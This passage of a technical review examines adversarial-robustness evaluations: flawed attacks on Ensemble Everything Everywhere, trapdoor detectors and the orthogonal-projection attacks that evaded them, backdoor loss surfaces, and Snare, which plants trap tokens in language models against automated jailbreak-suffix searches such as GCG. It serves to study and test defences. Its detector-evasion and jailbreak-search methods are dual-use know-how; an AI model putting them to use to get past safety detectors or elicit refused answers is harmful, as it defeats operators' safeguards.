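For the transfer step, they removed CrossMax, attacked the simpler network and tested the resulting images on the full defence. The large drop in accuracy shows that CrossMax had kept the attack from finding adversarial examples that also fooled the full defence. Randomness was the most visible feature of the plots, yet averaging over it lowered accuracy only about a quarter as much as bypassing CrossMax did. The minimum that remained in the second plot suggested that something besides randomness was hindering the attack, but the plots did not show how much.

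The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps, so we can't conclude that randomness contributed only five points of false robustness. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* reports an example with a defence that adds noise inside the network. Robust accuracy was 50.6% under plain PGD, 49.1% with EOT alone, 48.7% with smoothing alone and 34.8% with both. Each method had little effect until the other had removed its part of the obstacle. If EOT comes first, it appears to account for 1.5 points and smoothing for 14.3. If smoothing comes first, it appears to account for 1.9 points and EOT for 13.9.

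The same could be true of CrossMax and randomness. To find out, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to run EOT without the transfer step too. The small sample adds some uncertainty, since a drop of 5.1 points on 100 pictures is only about five pictures. The overall fall from 61.8% to 11.3% is far too large for either problem to explain.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had run their own, different check for masking in CrossMax. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 version, they replaced the $k$-th highest value with an average and attacked the new network. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. However, this test measures the attack's success against a different defence, which still has all the randomness of the original. The transfer test is more informative because it uses the simpler network only to find the pictures, then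 checks whether they fool the original.

### A unit test for attacks

Even without a plot or a better attack, Zhang and colleagues had evidence against the original evaluation. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test in which the researcher plants an adversarial example near each picture and checks whether the attack finds it. Shan and colleagues' trapdoors are also planted weaknesses, but they are meant to catch an attacker.

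For each picture, the test works as follows:

1. Sample random points well inside the attack budget and others on its edge.
2. Keep the network but replace its last layer with a new one that has only two labels, one for the inner points and one for the edge points.
3. Train this layer until it separates the two groups perfectly. If it cannot, skip the picture.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered picture.

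The unaltered picture belongs to the inner group, so every edge point is an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack finds none, it has missed examples that exist. The researcher also tries a similar number of random points, because passing the test is weak evidence that the attack works if random guessing can pass it too.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at a success rate of 95%. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences fell short of it. One of these attacks found a planted example for only 4% of pictures because a coding error changed the network's behaviour during the attack. After they fixed the error and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the success rate rose to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

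For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the pass rate was 60%. An attack that misses 40% of the adversarial examples known to exist cannot support a claim of robustness. Correcting the measured accuracy with this pass rate would also be unreliable. AutoAttack broke 38.2% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. If these were only 60% of the vulnerable ones, the true share would be 63.7% and the robust accuracy 36.3%, still far above the 11.3% found later. Planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones, so the test checks the attack and cannot measure the network's robustness.

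A flawed evaluation can also pass the test, as two did in Zimmermann and colleagues' study. One attacked the label the network predicted instead of the true label, so on pictures the network already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not detect this because the modified network always classifies the unaltered picture correctly.

### An error in the attack, and Fort's reply

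The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reported even lower robust accuracies, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that the attack exceeded its limit of 8/255. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four.

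Fort reported the problem in December 2024. Zhang and a co-author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged it within days, and the corrected paper gives the figures of 11.3% and 14%. Comparing every finished adversarial example with the original picture, which takes almost no time, would have caught the error. The defence looks somewhat better after the correction, but the original evaluation still greatly overstated its robustness.

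In a note responding to the first version, Fort says that the defence keeps meaningful robustness when the attack stays within the budget, and reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of a larger network. This does not contradict the 14% found by Zhang and colleagues, who attacked a smaller demonstration version. The new figure is also less than half the original 48%, and a better attack could lower it further.

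Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count against the defence, because they change what people see. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two attacked pictures with a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the same labels as the network, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. If this happened often, robust accuracy at 8/255 would understate how well the network's labels match people's, but two pictures are not enough to show that it does happen often. A proper test would use many randomly chosen pictures and also show people the unaltered versions, since CIFAR pictures are small and blurry, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack.

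## Trapdoored networks: a local minimum planted to catch attacks

The local minimum in the loss of Ensemble Everything Everywhere was a side effect of its design. Shan and colleagues set out to create one so that attacks would end up there and their detector could recognise the result. The defence fails if an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid the planted minimum.

### Planting and recognising a trapdoor

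A trapdoor Δ for a target label $y_t$ consists of a pattern δ and a mask $m$. For each pixel value $i$, adding the trapdoor gives

$$x'_i = (1 - m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,δ_i$$

The mask is zero over most of the picture and 0.1 inside a small square, where each pixel moves a tenth of the way towards a random value. A pixel with a brightness of 200 and a random value of 50 ends up at 185. To protect one label, Shan and colleagues used a 6 by 6 square in the bottom right corner, which covers 36 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. To protect every label, they gave each its own trapdoor of five 3 by 3 squares in random places.

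The network then learns two things at once:

$$\min_θ \; L(θ, x, y) + λ\,L(θ, x+Δ, y_t)$$

The term on the left is the ordinary training loss. The other term trains the network to assign the label $y_t$ to any picture with the trapdoor. Attackers use the same method to plant backdoors, but here the defender keeps the pattern secret and uses it as bait.

After training, the defender records a signature, which is the average activation pattern that the trapdoor causes:

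$$S_Δ = \mathbb{E}_x\left[g(x+Δ)\right]$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of neuron activations just before the softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. When the network later gives an input the label $y_t$, the detector compares that input's activations with the signature:

$$\cos(g(x), S_Δ) = \frac{g(x) \cdot S_Δ}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\, \lVert S_Δ \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector flags the input if the cosine exceeds a threshold. For a false positive rate of 5%, the defender sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of clean pictures.

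### The drawing of the loss

Shan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a figure of the loss for the target label in a normal and a trapdoored network. The trapdoored network has an extra large dip between two points, A and B, where an attack can easily converge. They call the figure an "intuitive visualization" in the caption and the loss function "hypothesized" in the text. The figure is drawn rather than measured, so the depth and width of the dip are not evidence about any real network.

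In the tested networks, at least 97% of pictures with a trapdoor got the target label, so the loss for that label must be low at $x+Δ$ for nearly all of them. But the training objective does not control the loss between $x$ and $x+Δ$. The defence needs a wide low region with a slope that leads into it from the original picture, but the region could instead be a narrow hole that most attacks miss.

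The trapdoor can also change pixels by more than an attack is allowed to. With a mask value of 0.1, the trapdoor can change a pixel by up to 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, while attacks on CIFAR-10 are commonly limited to 8. An attack with that limit often cannot reproduce the trapdoor itself and has to find a smaller change that causes similar activations.

### A planted minimum in one dimension

A made-up example with a single direction shows what the drawing implies. Let $t$ be the distance from the original picture, and let the normal network's loss for the target label be

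$$L_{\text{normal}}(t) = \frac{(t-4)^2}{8}$$

This is a smooth valley with its lowest point at $t = 4$. The trapdoored network has an extra dip near $t = 1$:

$$L_{\text{trap}}(t) = \frac{(t-4)^2}{8} - e^{-(t-1)^2/0.18}$$

| $t$ | Normal loss | Trapdoored loss | Place on the trapdoored curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | original picture |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 1.28 | slope into the dip |
| 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.10 | planted minimum |
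| 1.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 | ridge |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | slope beyond the ridge |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | original minimum |

A targeted attack that starts at $t = 0$ and takes small downhill steps stops near $t = 1.07$, where the loss is 0.10 and the target label has a probability of about 90%. It would have to climb the ridge near $t = 1.68$ to go further. An attack that starts at $t = 2$ is past the ridge and descends to the original minimum near $t = 4$. If an attacker picks starting points evenly between 0 and 4, about 42% of runs end in the trap and the rest reach the original minimum.

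Step size matters too. Sign steps of length 1 jump over the ridge, landing on $t = 1$, 2, 3 and 4, because the curve still slopes downwards at $t = 1$. An attacker who stops at the first success, however, would stop at $t = 1$, inside the trap.

With two labels, a network predicts the target label once that label's loss falls below 0.69. This happens at about $t = 1.65$ in the normal network and at about $t = 0.72$ in the trapdoored network. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 could therefore fool the trapdoored network in this direction but not the normal one.

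### Minima that capture and minima that stall

The planted minimum in the example captures the attack. The attack succeeds, since the network gives the target label, but the result carries the trapdoor's signature. A shallower dip would have a different effect. Suppose the extra dip were half as deep and centred on $t = 0.5$:

$$L_{\text{stall}}(t) = \frac{(t-4)^2}{8} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(t-0.5)^2/0.18}$$

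Small steps from $t = 0$ now settle near $t = 0.68$ at a loss of 0.96. The target label has a probability of only 38% there, so the attack has failed. A detector has nothing to recognise. The measured robust accuracy goes up although the network is no safer, an effect called gradient masking.

Both formulas only subtract from the normal loss, so they don't raise it anywhere. Every change that fooled the normal network still fools the altered one. Real training can move the natural adversarial examples, but the trapdoor objective has no term to remove them.

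The two kinds of minimum can look alike in a plot without a vertical scale, but they differ in the loss at the bottom and the label the network gives there. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time when the detector was off, so the trapdoors did not work by stalling attacks. Researchers have since planted minima in a language model too, where stalling is one possible outcome.

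### Measured surfaces of backdoored networks

No one seems to have published a measurement of the surface in the drawing for a trapdoored image classifier. The closest research is on backdoored networks, because attackers plant backdoors in much the same way that defenders plant trapdoors.

*Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) added noise to pictures that contained an active trigger (the pattern that sets off a backdoor) and found that the network's answer stayed the same. The answer was much less stable around clean pictures, or pictures with a pattern the network had not learned. This suggests that a planted region can be broad and flat, but it does not show whether the loss slopes down to that region from a clean picture.

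Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured a slice that starts at unaltered pictures. They computed the average shift that a trigger causes in a CIFAR-10 network's internal features, then moved the features of 100 pictures along it. The average probability of the backdoor's label was about 7% at the start, about 90% at 0.6 of the full shift, and nearly 100% from the full shift to 1.5 times that shift. The loss for that label therefore appears to fall and then level off, rather than rise again as it would beyond a local minimum.

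This slice cannot really test the drawing, however. Abad and colleagues' analysis treats the features as the input to the network's last linear layer. Along a straight line in that space, the logits change at a constant rate, and the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits, so the loss along the line cannot have two separate valleys with a ridge between them. An attacker changes pixels rather than features, and a complicated surface would arise in the layers between the two.

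*LMSanitator* (2023), a method for finding backdoors in language models, includes loss-surface plots centred on a known trigger and links easier convergence to the basins that triggers create. *BEAGLE* (2023), in contrast to the trapdoor drawing, illustrates the backdoored region as a small area that a search from a clean picture can hardly reach, because the cross-entropy surface is so rugged. This search looks for one change that works on many pictures, which is harder than fooling the network on one. Even so, the two drawings cannot both describe a typical planted region.

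*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that clean networks had smoother loss surfaces than backdoored ones, but the surfaces were in weight space. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a toolkit for backdoor research, plots the loss on a plane defined by two random directions, which is very unlikely to contain a trigger.

### Where attacks on backdoored networks end up

If planted regions attract attacks, adversarial examples for backdoored networks should resemble pictures with the trigger. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. A backdoored network's adversarial examples had last-layer features closer to those of triggered pictures than a clean network's did. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same similarity and suggests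 that adversarial examples and triggered pictures activate the same neurons.

More recent results are less favourable. Abad and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and found that the backdoor's label was among the least common wrong answers. With one type of trigger, only 1.03% of attacked pictures got that label. They conclude that the backdoor region is not close to most pictures, so an untargeted attack crosses a nearer decision boundary first.

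*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that whether attacks use a backdoor depends on its trigger. On CIFAR-100, attacks on networks with a "Blended" trigger, a faint image laid over the whole picture, produced the backdoor's label in 0.2% of cases, compared with about 1% if they were spread evenly over the 99 wrong labels. For two subtler triggers, the attacks that did reach the backdoor's label changed the network's activations in a similar direction to the trigger, but for a visible patch they mostly did not.

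These findings do not refute the trapdoor defence, whose evaluation used targeted attacks. Abad and colleagues found that targeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 reached the backdoor's label on 98.18% of CIFAR-10 pictures when the trigger was a patch, and on 22.34% when the trigger varied from picture to picture. But success does not show that an attack used the backdoor, because ordinary adversarial examples for that label also exist. The results do suggest that if a defender protects only one label, untargeted attacks can still reach others.

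### A plot that would test the drawing

A direct test needs a plane that contains both the trapdoor and a natural adversarial example. From a correctly classified picture $x$, one axis should point to $x+Δ$ and the other to an adversarial example with the same target label but without the trapdoor's signature. Height should show the loss for the target label, and colour could show the cosine with the signature. A network with the same design and training data but no trapdoor should be plotted the same way.

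A low point at $x+Δ$ is expected, since training put it there. The plot is more informative if it shows how wide the low region is, whether the slope at $x$ leads into it, and whether a ridge separates it from the natural adversarial example. It should also mark the attacker's budget, because an attack that stays within the budget cannot reach a dip outside it.

Even this plane could miss where attacks end up. Abad and colleagues show that many different changes to a picture can activate the same backdoor, so an attack might leave the plane and reach a region with the trapdoor's signature but a different pattern of pixels. The researcher should also run PGD from many starting points and record each run's final loss and its cosine with the signature. If most runs end at a low loss and a high cosine in the trapdoored network only, the drawing's main claim would hold even if the true surface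 looked quite different.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) made a simpler version of one of these checks. It compared the input gradients of clean and backdoored linear classifiers and found that the backdoored classifiers' gradients were largest at the trigger's location. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every picture, so a learned trigger must show up even at clean pictures, but a deep network's gradient at a clean picture may not reveal the trigger.

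### Detection rates against ordinary attacks

Shan and colleagues measured where attacks ended up, but not the loss surface the attacks followed. They ran six attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on networks for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces. In the trapdoored traffic-sign network, adversarial examples had clearly higher cosine similarity to the signature than clean images did, while in a network without trapdoors there was no clear difference. This is good evidence that the trapdoor changed the result of the attacks.

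With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94.0% of adversarial examples in every combination of attack and dataset at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 88.3% at a rate of 2%. With only one label protected, it caught at least 93.8% at a false positive rate of 5%. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by at most 1.04 percentage points, even in the face network, which had 1,283 trapdoors.

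A false positive rate of 5% is high if attacks are rare. If ten of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, the detector would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 500 clean pictures.

One experiment by Shan and colleagues fits the idea of a deep planted minimum particularly well. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting that makes it continue after the network's answer has changed. As they raised this setting from 0 to 100, their detection rate never fell below 97%, and it reached 100% at settings above 80. A rival detector's rate fell below 2% at a setting of 50. They suggest that stronger attacks are less likely to get stuck in minor local minima and more likely to follow the trapdoor. However, none of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

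### Attacks made on a clean copy

An attacker could try to avoid the trap by making adversarial examples on a network without one, then using them against the trapdoored network. Shan and colleagues tested this with two such networks. Targeted examples made on the original network, from before the trapdoor was added, succeeded against the trapdoored one at most 3% of the time. Those made on a copy whose trapdoor had been trained away succeeded at most 6.7% of the time.

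They were surprised by the result and concluded that the trapdoor changes the network a great deal. That is possible, but their table of transfer results has no control. Targeted examples often transfer badly between ordinary networks too, so the same test on two clean networks with different random starting weights would have shown how much of the failure was due to the trapdoor. Poor transfer also shows only that the clean network's adversarial examples do not work on the trapdoored network, which can still have others of its own.

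An attacker's third option is to train a substitute on the trapdoored network's answers. On traffic signs, the substitute also learned the trapdoors, and the detector caught more than 95% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute.

### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues also give two theorems. Suppose adding the trapdoor produces the target label with a probability of at least $1-μ$. The first theorem states that if an altered picture has nearly the same activations as a picture with the trapdoor, it also produces the target label with a probability of at least $1-μ$. The second allows for a difference between the defender's pictures and the attacker's. If the two distributions differ by at most ρ in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event), the bound becomes

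$$1 - (μ + ρ)$$

With μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, for instance, such an attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

The theorems thus show that similarity to the trapdoor leads to a successful attack. Detection requires the converse, that every successful attack is similar to the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove that an attacker will always follow the trapdoors. They rely on their experiments for this, so the choice of attacks in those experiments is crucial.

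### Adding the detector to the attack

An attacker who knows about the detector has two goals, to get the wrong label and to keep the cosine with the signature low. The usual approach is to combine them into one quantity to minimise:

$$J(x') = L(θ, x', y_t) + λ \cos(g(x'), S_Δ)$$

This surface differs from the one in the drawing. The planted minimum has a low target loss but a high similarity to the signature, so adding the similarity to the loss removes this minimum. Natural adversarial examples with a low similarity to the signature still have a low sum.

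In the one-dimensional example, let the similarity be $e^{-(t-1)^2/0.18}$, which peaks at the trapdoor. With λ = 1, it cancels the planted dip exactly and leaves the normal loss, so small steps from $t = 0$ reach $t = 4$. With λ = 2, the dip becomes a hill, and small steps stall in front of it near $t = 0.4$, where the target label has a probability of only 23%. A badly chosen λ can therefore make the defence look strong when the attack is merely stuck. With a real image, the attack can go around the hill because it can move in thousands of directions.

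A plot of the target loss alone shows the problem faced by an attacker who ignores the detector. To represent the problem for an attacker who knows about the detector, the plot would have to show the target loss combined with the detector's score, or mark the region where the detector doesn't flag inputs.

### Carlini's break

In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) attacked the baseline version of the defence within its original perturbation limit of 8/255. The results use the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial example higher than a random clean picture. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

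The simplest attack took 100 gradient steps on a weighted sum of the two goals. The weight was λ = 8, chosen after a manual search showed that 5 was too small and 10 too large. This attack lowered the AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formulation without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. The narrow range of useful weights is one possible reason.

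An improved attack switched between the goals. While the network still gave the right label, the attack raised the loss for that label. Once the label was wrong, it lowered the similarity to the signature. The two kinds of step often pointed in opposite directions and undid each other's progress. Carlini therefore removed from each loss step the part that lay along the detector's gradient. For a loss gradient $g_x$ and a detector gradient $g_d$, the exact projection is

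$$g_x - \frac{g_x \cdot g_d}{\lVert g_d \rVert^2}\, g_d$$

If $g_x$ is (3, 4) and $g_d$ is (1, 0), the attack moves along (0, 4). A small step in that direction still raises the loss but hardly changes the similarity. This attack lowered the AUC to 0.02, so the detector nearly always scored adversarial examples as less suspicious than clean pictures. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught no adversarial examples.

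Keeping the signature secret did not help. Carlini ran an ordinary attack on many pictures, averaged the resulting activations and used the average in place of the signature. This works because ordinary attacks converge on the trapdoor, and the more reliably they do, the closer the average is to the real signature.

The attack took two and a half hours, from first reading the code to the final result. It also shows that the network must have had many adversarial examples within the budget that did not resemble the trapdoor, a question the transfer results left open.

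### Randomised signatures and orthogonal gradients

Shan and colleagues worked with Carlini before publication and amended the defence. The detector now compares only a random sample of neurons, and the defender can switch to a new sample at any time. An attacker who lowers the similarity over all neurons may still leave it high in the sample the detector uses. Shan and colleagues also tried several trapdoors per label.

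Shan and colleagues tested this on MNIST against two attacks that ran for up to 10,000 steps. When the attacker knew the signature, nearly 90% of attacks succeeded and evaded the original detector. Using only 5% of the neurons reduced this to about 40%, and extra trapdoors made little difference. When the attacker had to estimate the signature, the two changes together reduced the success rate to below 40%. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and accepted that both attacks break the basic defence. A 40% success rate is still a serious weakness, and an attacker could also average the gradient over many random samples of neurons, as attackers do with other random defences. Carlini's note did not analyse the amended version.

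Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, developed the switching attack into a general method and used it on four detectors. They argue that an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals can suffer from "perturbation waste", using its allowed perturbation to make the detector even less likely to flag a picture that the network still labels correctly. Their selective version works on fooling the network when the picture lacks the target label, and on evading the detector when it has that label. Their orthogonal version also removes the part of each step that would disturb the other goal.

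The attacks on the trapdoor defence used Shan and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 networks and randomly chosen target labels. An attack counted as a success only if the network gave the picture the target label and the detector did not flag it.

| Attack | Budget | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.01 | 100% | 93% |
| Selective | 0.01 | 99.8% | 50.5% |
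| Orthogonal | 0.031 | 100% | 92% |
| Selective | 0.031 | 99.6% | 62.8% |

The original evaluation reported a 2% success rate for attackers at the smaller budget. Even at a false positive rate of 50%, where the detector rejects half of all clean pictures, the orthogonal attack succeeds more than nine times in ten. The paper's text puts this success rate above 99.9%, which does not match its table, but the defence fails on either figure. The trap did work as intended against plain FGSM, which is not designed to avoid it, and the detector caught that attack with an AUC of 0.994.

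Bryniarski and colleagues describe the random choice of neurons as part of the defence they attacked. They say the detector uses the same sample of neurons as the signature, so the test may not cover a defender who keeps switching samples. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the attack's adversarial examples evaded their detector.

### Trapdoors for text and for private training data

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, also use the idea to defend text classifiers against universal triggers, which are short phrases that change the network's answer on almost any text. Two added words can reduce a film-review classifier's accuracy on one class to below 2%. DARCY trains the classifier to associate chosen words, such as "queen gambit", with a label, so that an attacker's search for a trigger converges on them. Le and colleagues describe this as baiting "multiple optima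 on the loss landscape", though their main evidence is again the detection rate, which was up to 99% with less than 2% false positives in most cases.

*Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) uses trapdoors to protect training data. In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct a person's face by searching for pictures to which a face recognition network gives a high probability of being that person. Trapdoors create an easier way to reach a high probability. Against a strong attack called PLG-MI, the share of reconstructions that a separate network recognised as the right person fell from 95.8% to 6.2%. The face recognition network's accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 86.2% to 81.4%.

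The trapdoors of Shan and colleagues did not work against model inversion attacks, which usually search only among realistic faces, so Liu and Chen trained trapdoors that blend into natural pictures. They state that they cannot guarantee these will always mislead attacks. An adaptive attack that knew the signatures produced faces much closer to the private ones, and an attack that first copied the network's behaviour into new networks still had an accuracy of 61.3%.

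## Snare: planted minima in a language model

Language models also have loss surfaces over their inputs, and *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) plants minima in these surfaces to defend against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Snare targets automated attacks that add a suffix, a short string of text, to a harmful question and keep changing the suffix until the model complies. The suffix can take so many forms that a filter has no fixed pattern to match.

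### A surface made of separate points

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Unlike a pixel, which can get slightly brighter, a token can only be replaced by another token, so a prompt's nearest neighbours differ from it by one substitution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about two million such neighbours, and there is no valid text between it and any of them.

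The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss does have a gradient with respect to these numbers. If $e$ is the embedding of the current token and $e'$ that of a possible replacement, the gradient predicts the change in the loss:

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_e L$$

FGSM relies on the same kind of linear estimate, but the distance between two token embeddings can be large enough to make the estimate badly wrong. Gradient-based searches over text therefore use the estimate only to shortlist substitutions, then run the model on the candidates to find the actual loss.

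This ranking is noisy even in an undefended model. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) studied a search of this kind that looks for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The substitutions that helped had gradient ranks spread almost evenly over the shortlist, although the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Repeated runs from the same starting text also ended at different activations, with a median range of 20% of the feature's highest activation in a text dataset. Searches over text can thus get stuck in local minima even when no defense has added them.

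### What a plot over prompts can show

One way to get a continuous surface is to move the embeddings instead of the tokens. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) plots a loss based on the model's refusals along two random directions in embedding space, from −0.02 to 0.02 in steps of 0.001. This gives 1,681 measured points, as in many image plots. But almost none of them correspond to text anyone could type. Each height is also an average over a set of queries, which can smooth away bumps that occur in different places for different queries.

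The alternative is to plot only real prompts. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) places prompts by the first two principal components of their embeddings (the two directions in which the embeddings vary most) and draws each prompt's performance as a bar. Nearby prompts usually performed similarly, but slight changes sometimes had a large effect. The heights between the bars are unknown, and neighbouring bars may be far apart in the dimensions the plot omits. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that its own plots of text sequences that get stuck may miss further traps in the 766 dimensions not shown.

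Roughness can also be measured without drawing a surface. *SAGE* (2026) compares the accuracies of pairs of real prompts at different distances, using 58 to 96 prompts per task, and fits a curve for how quickly their similarity fades:

$$\rho(d) = e^{-d/a}$$

At a distance $d = a$, the correlation has fallen to 37%, so a small $a$ means a rugged landscape. The result depends on how the researcher measures distance. *SAGE* uses embeddings, while *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) defines the sharpness of a prompt by how much performance varies among prompts with a similar meaning. A suffix search moves by substituting tokens, so a surface that is smooth across prompts with similar meanings may still be rough for the search.

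### Trap tokens and training terms

Du and colleagues choose 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text. For two of their three models, they use word forms without the usual leading space, which the model treats as separate tokens. They then train a small set of extra weights, at most about 0.1% of the model's total. Training alternates between ordinary instructions, which preserve the model's normal behaviour, and harmful questions followed by a suffix with trap tokens.

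Four terms shape the model's response to harmful questions. The first makes the attacker's loss lower for a suffix with trap tokens than for the same suffix without them, and the second makes the gradient favour the traps. The third keeps the attacker's loss above a safety level so the model still does not comply. The fourth concerns the meaning of the model's answers where a search stops.

Du and colleagues intend the attacker's search either to stall at a suffix that does not work or to succeed with a suffix containing trap tokens, which the defender can recognise. The image trapdoor defence was instead designed to let attacks succeed, and its protection came entirely from a detector that adaptive attacks later evaded.

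The first and third terms pull against each other. Let $S$ be an ordinary suffix and $S'$ its version with trap tokens. With the published settings, the two aims are roughly

$$L(S') \le L(S) - 0.42 \qquad \text{and} \qquad L(S') \ge 2.0$$

If the ordinary suffix has a loss of 3.0, a trap loss between 2.0 and 2.58 satisfies both aims. If the ordinary suffix has a loss of 2.2, the trap would need a loss of at most 1.78, which is below the safety level of 2.0. Both aims can hold only where the ordinary loss is at least 2.42. Below that, training must raise the ordinary loss or fall short of one aim. The planted dip must therefore be shallow, more like a minimum that stalls an attack than one that captures it.

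The safety level applies to the suffixes used in training, and a search can find others. On one defended model, a gradient search reached an average best loss of 1.22 without producing a harmful answer. If that loss is on the same scale as the safety level, the search got well below that level.

### Blocked attacks and traced attacks

The main experiment used three open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Vicuna-13B), 100 harmful queries and five suffix-based attacks, or 1,500 attempts in total. GCG and Probe use the gradient to rank substitutions, JSAA is a random local search, AutoDAN stops at the first answer that is not a refusal, and Transfer searches for suffixes that work on several models. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful.

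| Attack | Success, no defence | Raw success, Snare | Successes traced | Untraced success, Snare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35% | 3.00% | 4 of 9 | 1.67% |
| AutoDAN | 46% | 1.33% | 3 of 4 | 0.33% |
| Probe | 30% | 1.67% | 1 of 5 | 1.33% |
| Transfer | 69% | 30.33% | 91 of 91 | 0.00% |
| JSAA | 85% | 5.00% | 10 of 15 | 1.67% |
| All | 53% | 8.27% | 109 of 124 | 1.00% |

Du and colleagues summarise these results as a fall in attack success from 0.53 to 0.01, with 87.90% of successful jailbreaks traced. The 0.01 excludes the 109 traced jailbreaks, in which the model still gave the harmful answer. Counting them, the success rate was 8.27%. Most of the improvement still comes from attacks that failed outright, since about 800 attempts succeeded without the defence and 124 with it.

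Whether a traced attack success counts as a failure depends on what the operator does with the trace. An operator who checks for trap tokens before the model replies can block the answer, while one who checks the logs afterwards can only investigate. Without traced successes, Snare's attack success rate is 0.01, which matches the best separate guard models. Those models screen prompts or answers and had rates of 0.00 to 0.01. With traced successes included, Snare's rate is 0.08, which is worse than those models and only slightly better than the 0.10 for the detection method from *Gradient Cuff*.

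The tracing rate also depends heavily on one attack. Transfer produced 91 of the 124 successes, and all 91 were traced. Across the other four attacks, 18 of 33 successes were traced, or 55%.

### How strong a trace is

The trace score is the proportion of trap tokens in a prompt. Du and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores for ordinary text, which was zero, so a single trap token counts as a trace. Raising the threshold to 1% lowers the tracing rate from 87.90% to 76.61%. Raising it to 3% lowers the rate to 4.03%, or 5 of the 124 successes, because trap tokens make up no more than 3% of most traced prompts.

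There is good evidence that the training caused trap tokens to appear in Qwen's suffixes. When GCG attacked the undefended model, none of the 100 final suffixes contained a trap token, compared with 20 for the defended model. The evidence for Vicuna is weaker. Its traps are matched as character strings rather than as tokens, and at least three in ten random token sequences scored above zero. Suffixes from these searches often resemble random tokens, so some of Vicuna's matches may be coincidences.

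Ordinary text can trigger a trace too. Across three sets of English questions and passages, the false trace rate averaged 0.23% for Qwen and LLaMA and 4.95% for Vicuna. Code might give different rates, because one of the trap tokens, "String" without a leading space, is common in code.

### Measured losses and a drawn surface

The evidence that Snare reshapes the search consists of a drawing of the landscape at the start of the paper and a later figure based on measured losses. The later figure projects suffixes from several runs onto two principal components and shows one representative run on each model. The run on the undefended model converges smoothly, while the run on the defended model wanders across a rugged surface. But software estimated the surface between the suffixes whose loss was known, so some of the ridges may come from this interpolation or from the flattening to two dimensions.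 The figure cannot establish that a local minimum exists, which would require testing the one-token neighbours of a suffix and finding that none has a lower loss.

The loss curves are better evidence, because they show losses that the searches reached. The loss stayed higher with Snare on all three models under both GCG and Probe. On LLaMA, the defended model's loss fell slightly and then levelled off, while the undefended model's loss kept falling. Du and colleagues divide each curve by its starting value, so the curves show relative progress rather than how close each search came to success.

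A plateau could mean that the search is stuck in a planted minimum or that the model has few working suffixes left to find. The attack results suggest that both are partly true. Hand-written jailbreaks do not follow a loss surface, yet their average success fell from 0.38 to 0.04, which suggests that Snare removed many of the prompts that can jailbreak the model. The success of JSAA, which does not need the gradient, also fell sharply. But Transfer succeeded twice as often as GCG on the undefended models and ten times as often on the defended ones, so GCG evidently missed many working suffixes that remained.

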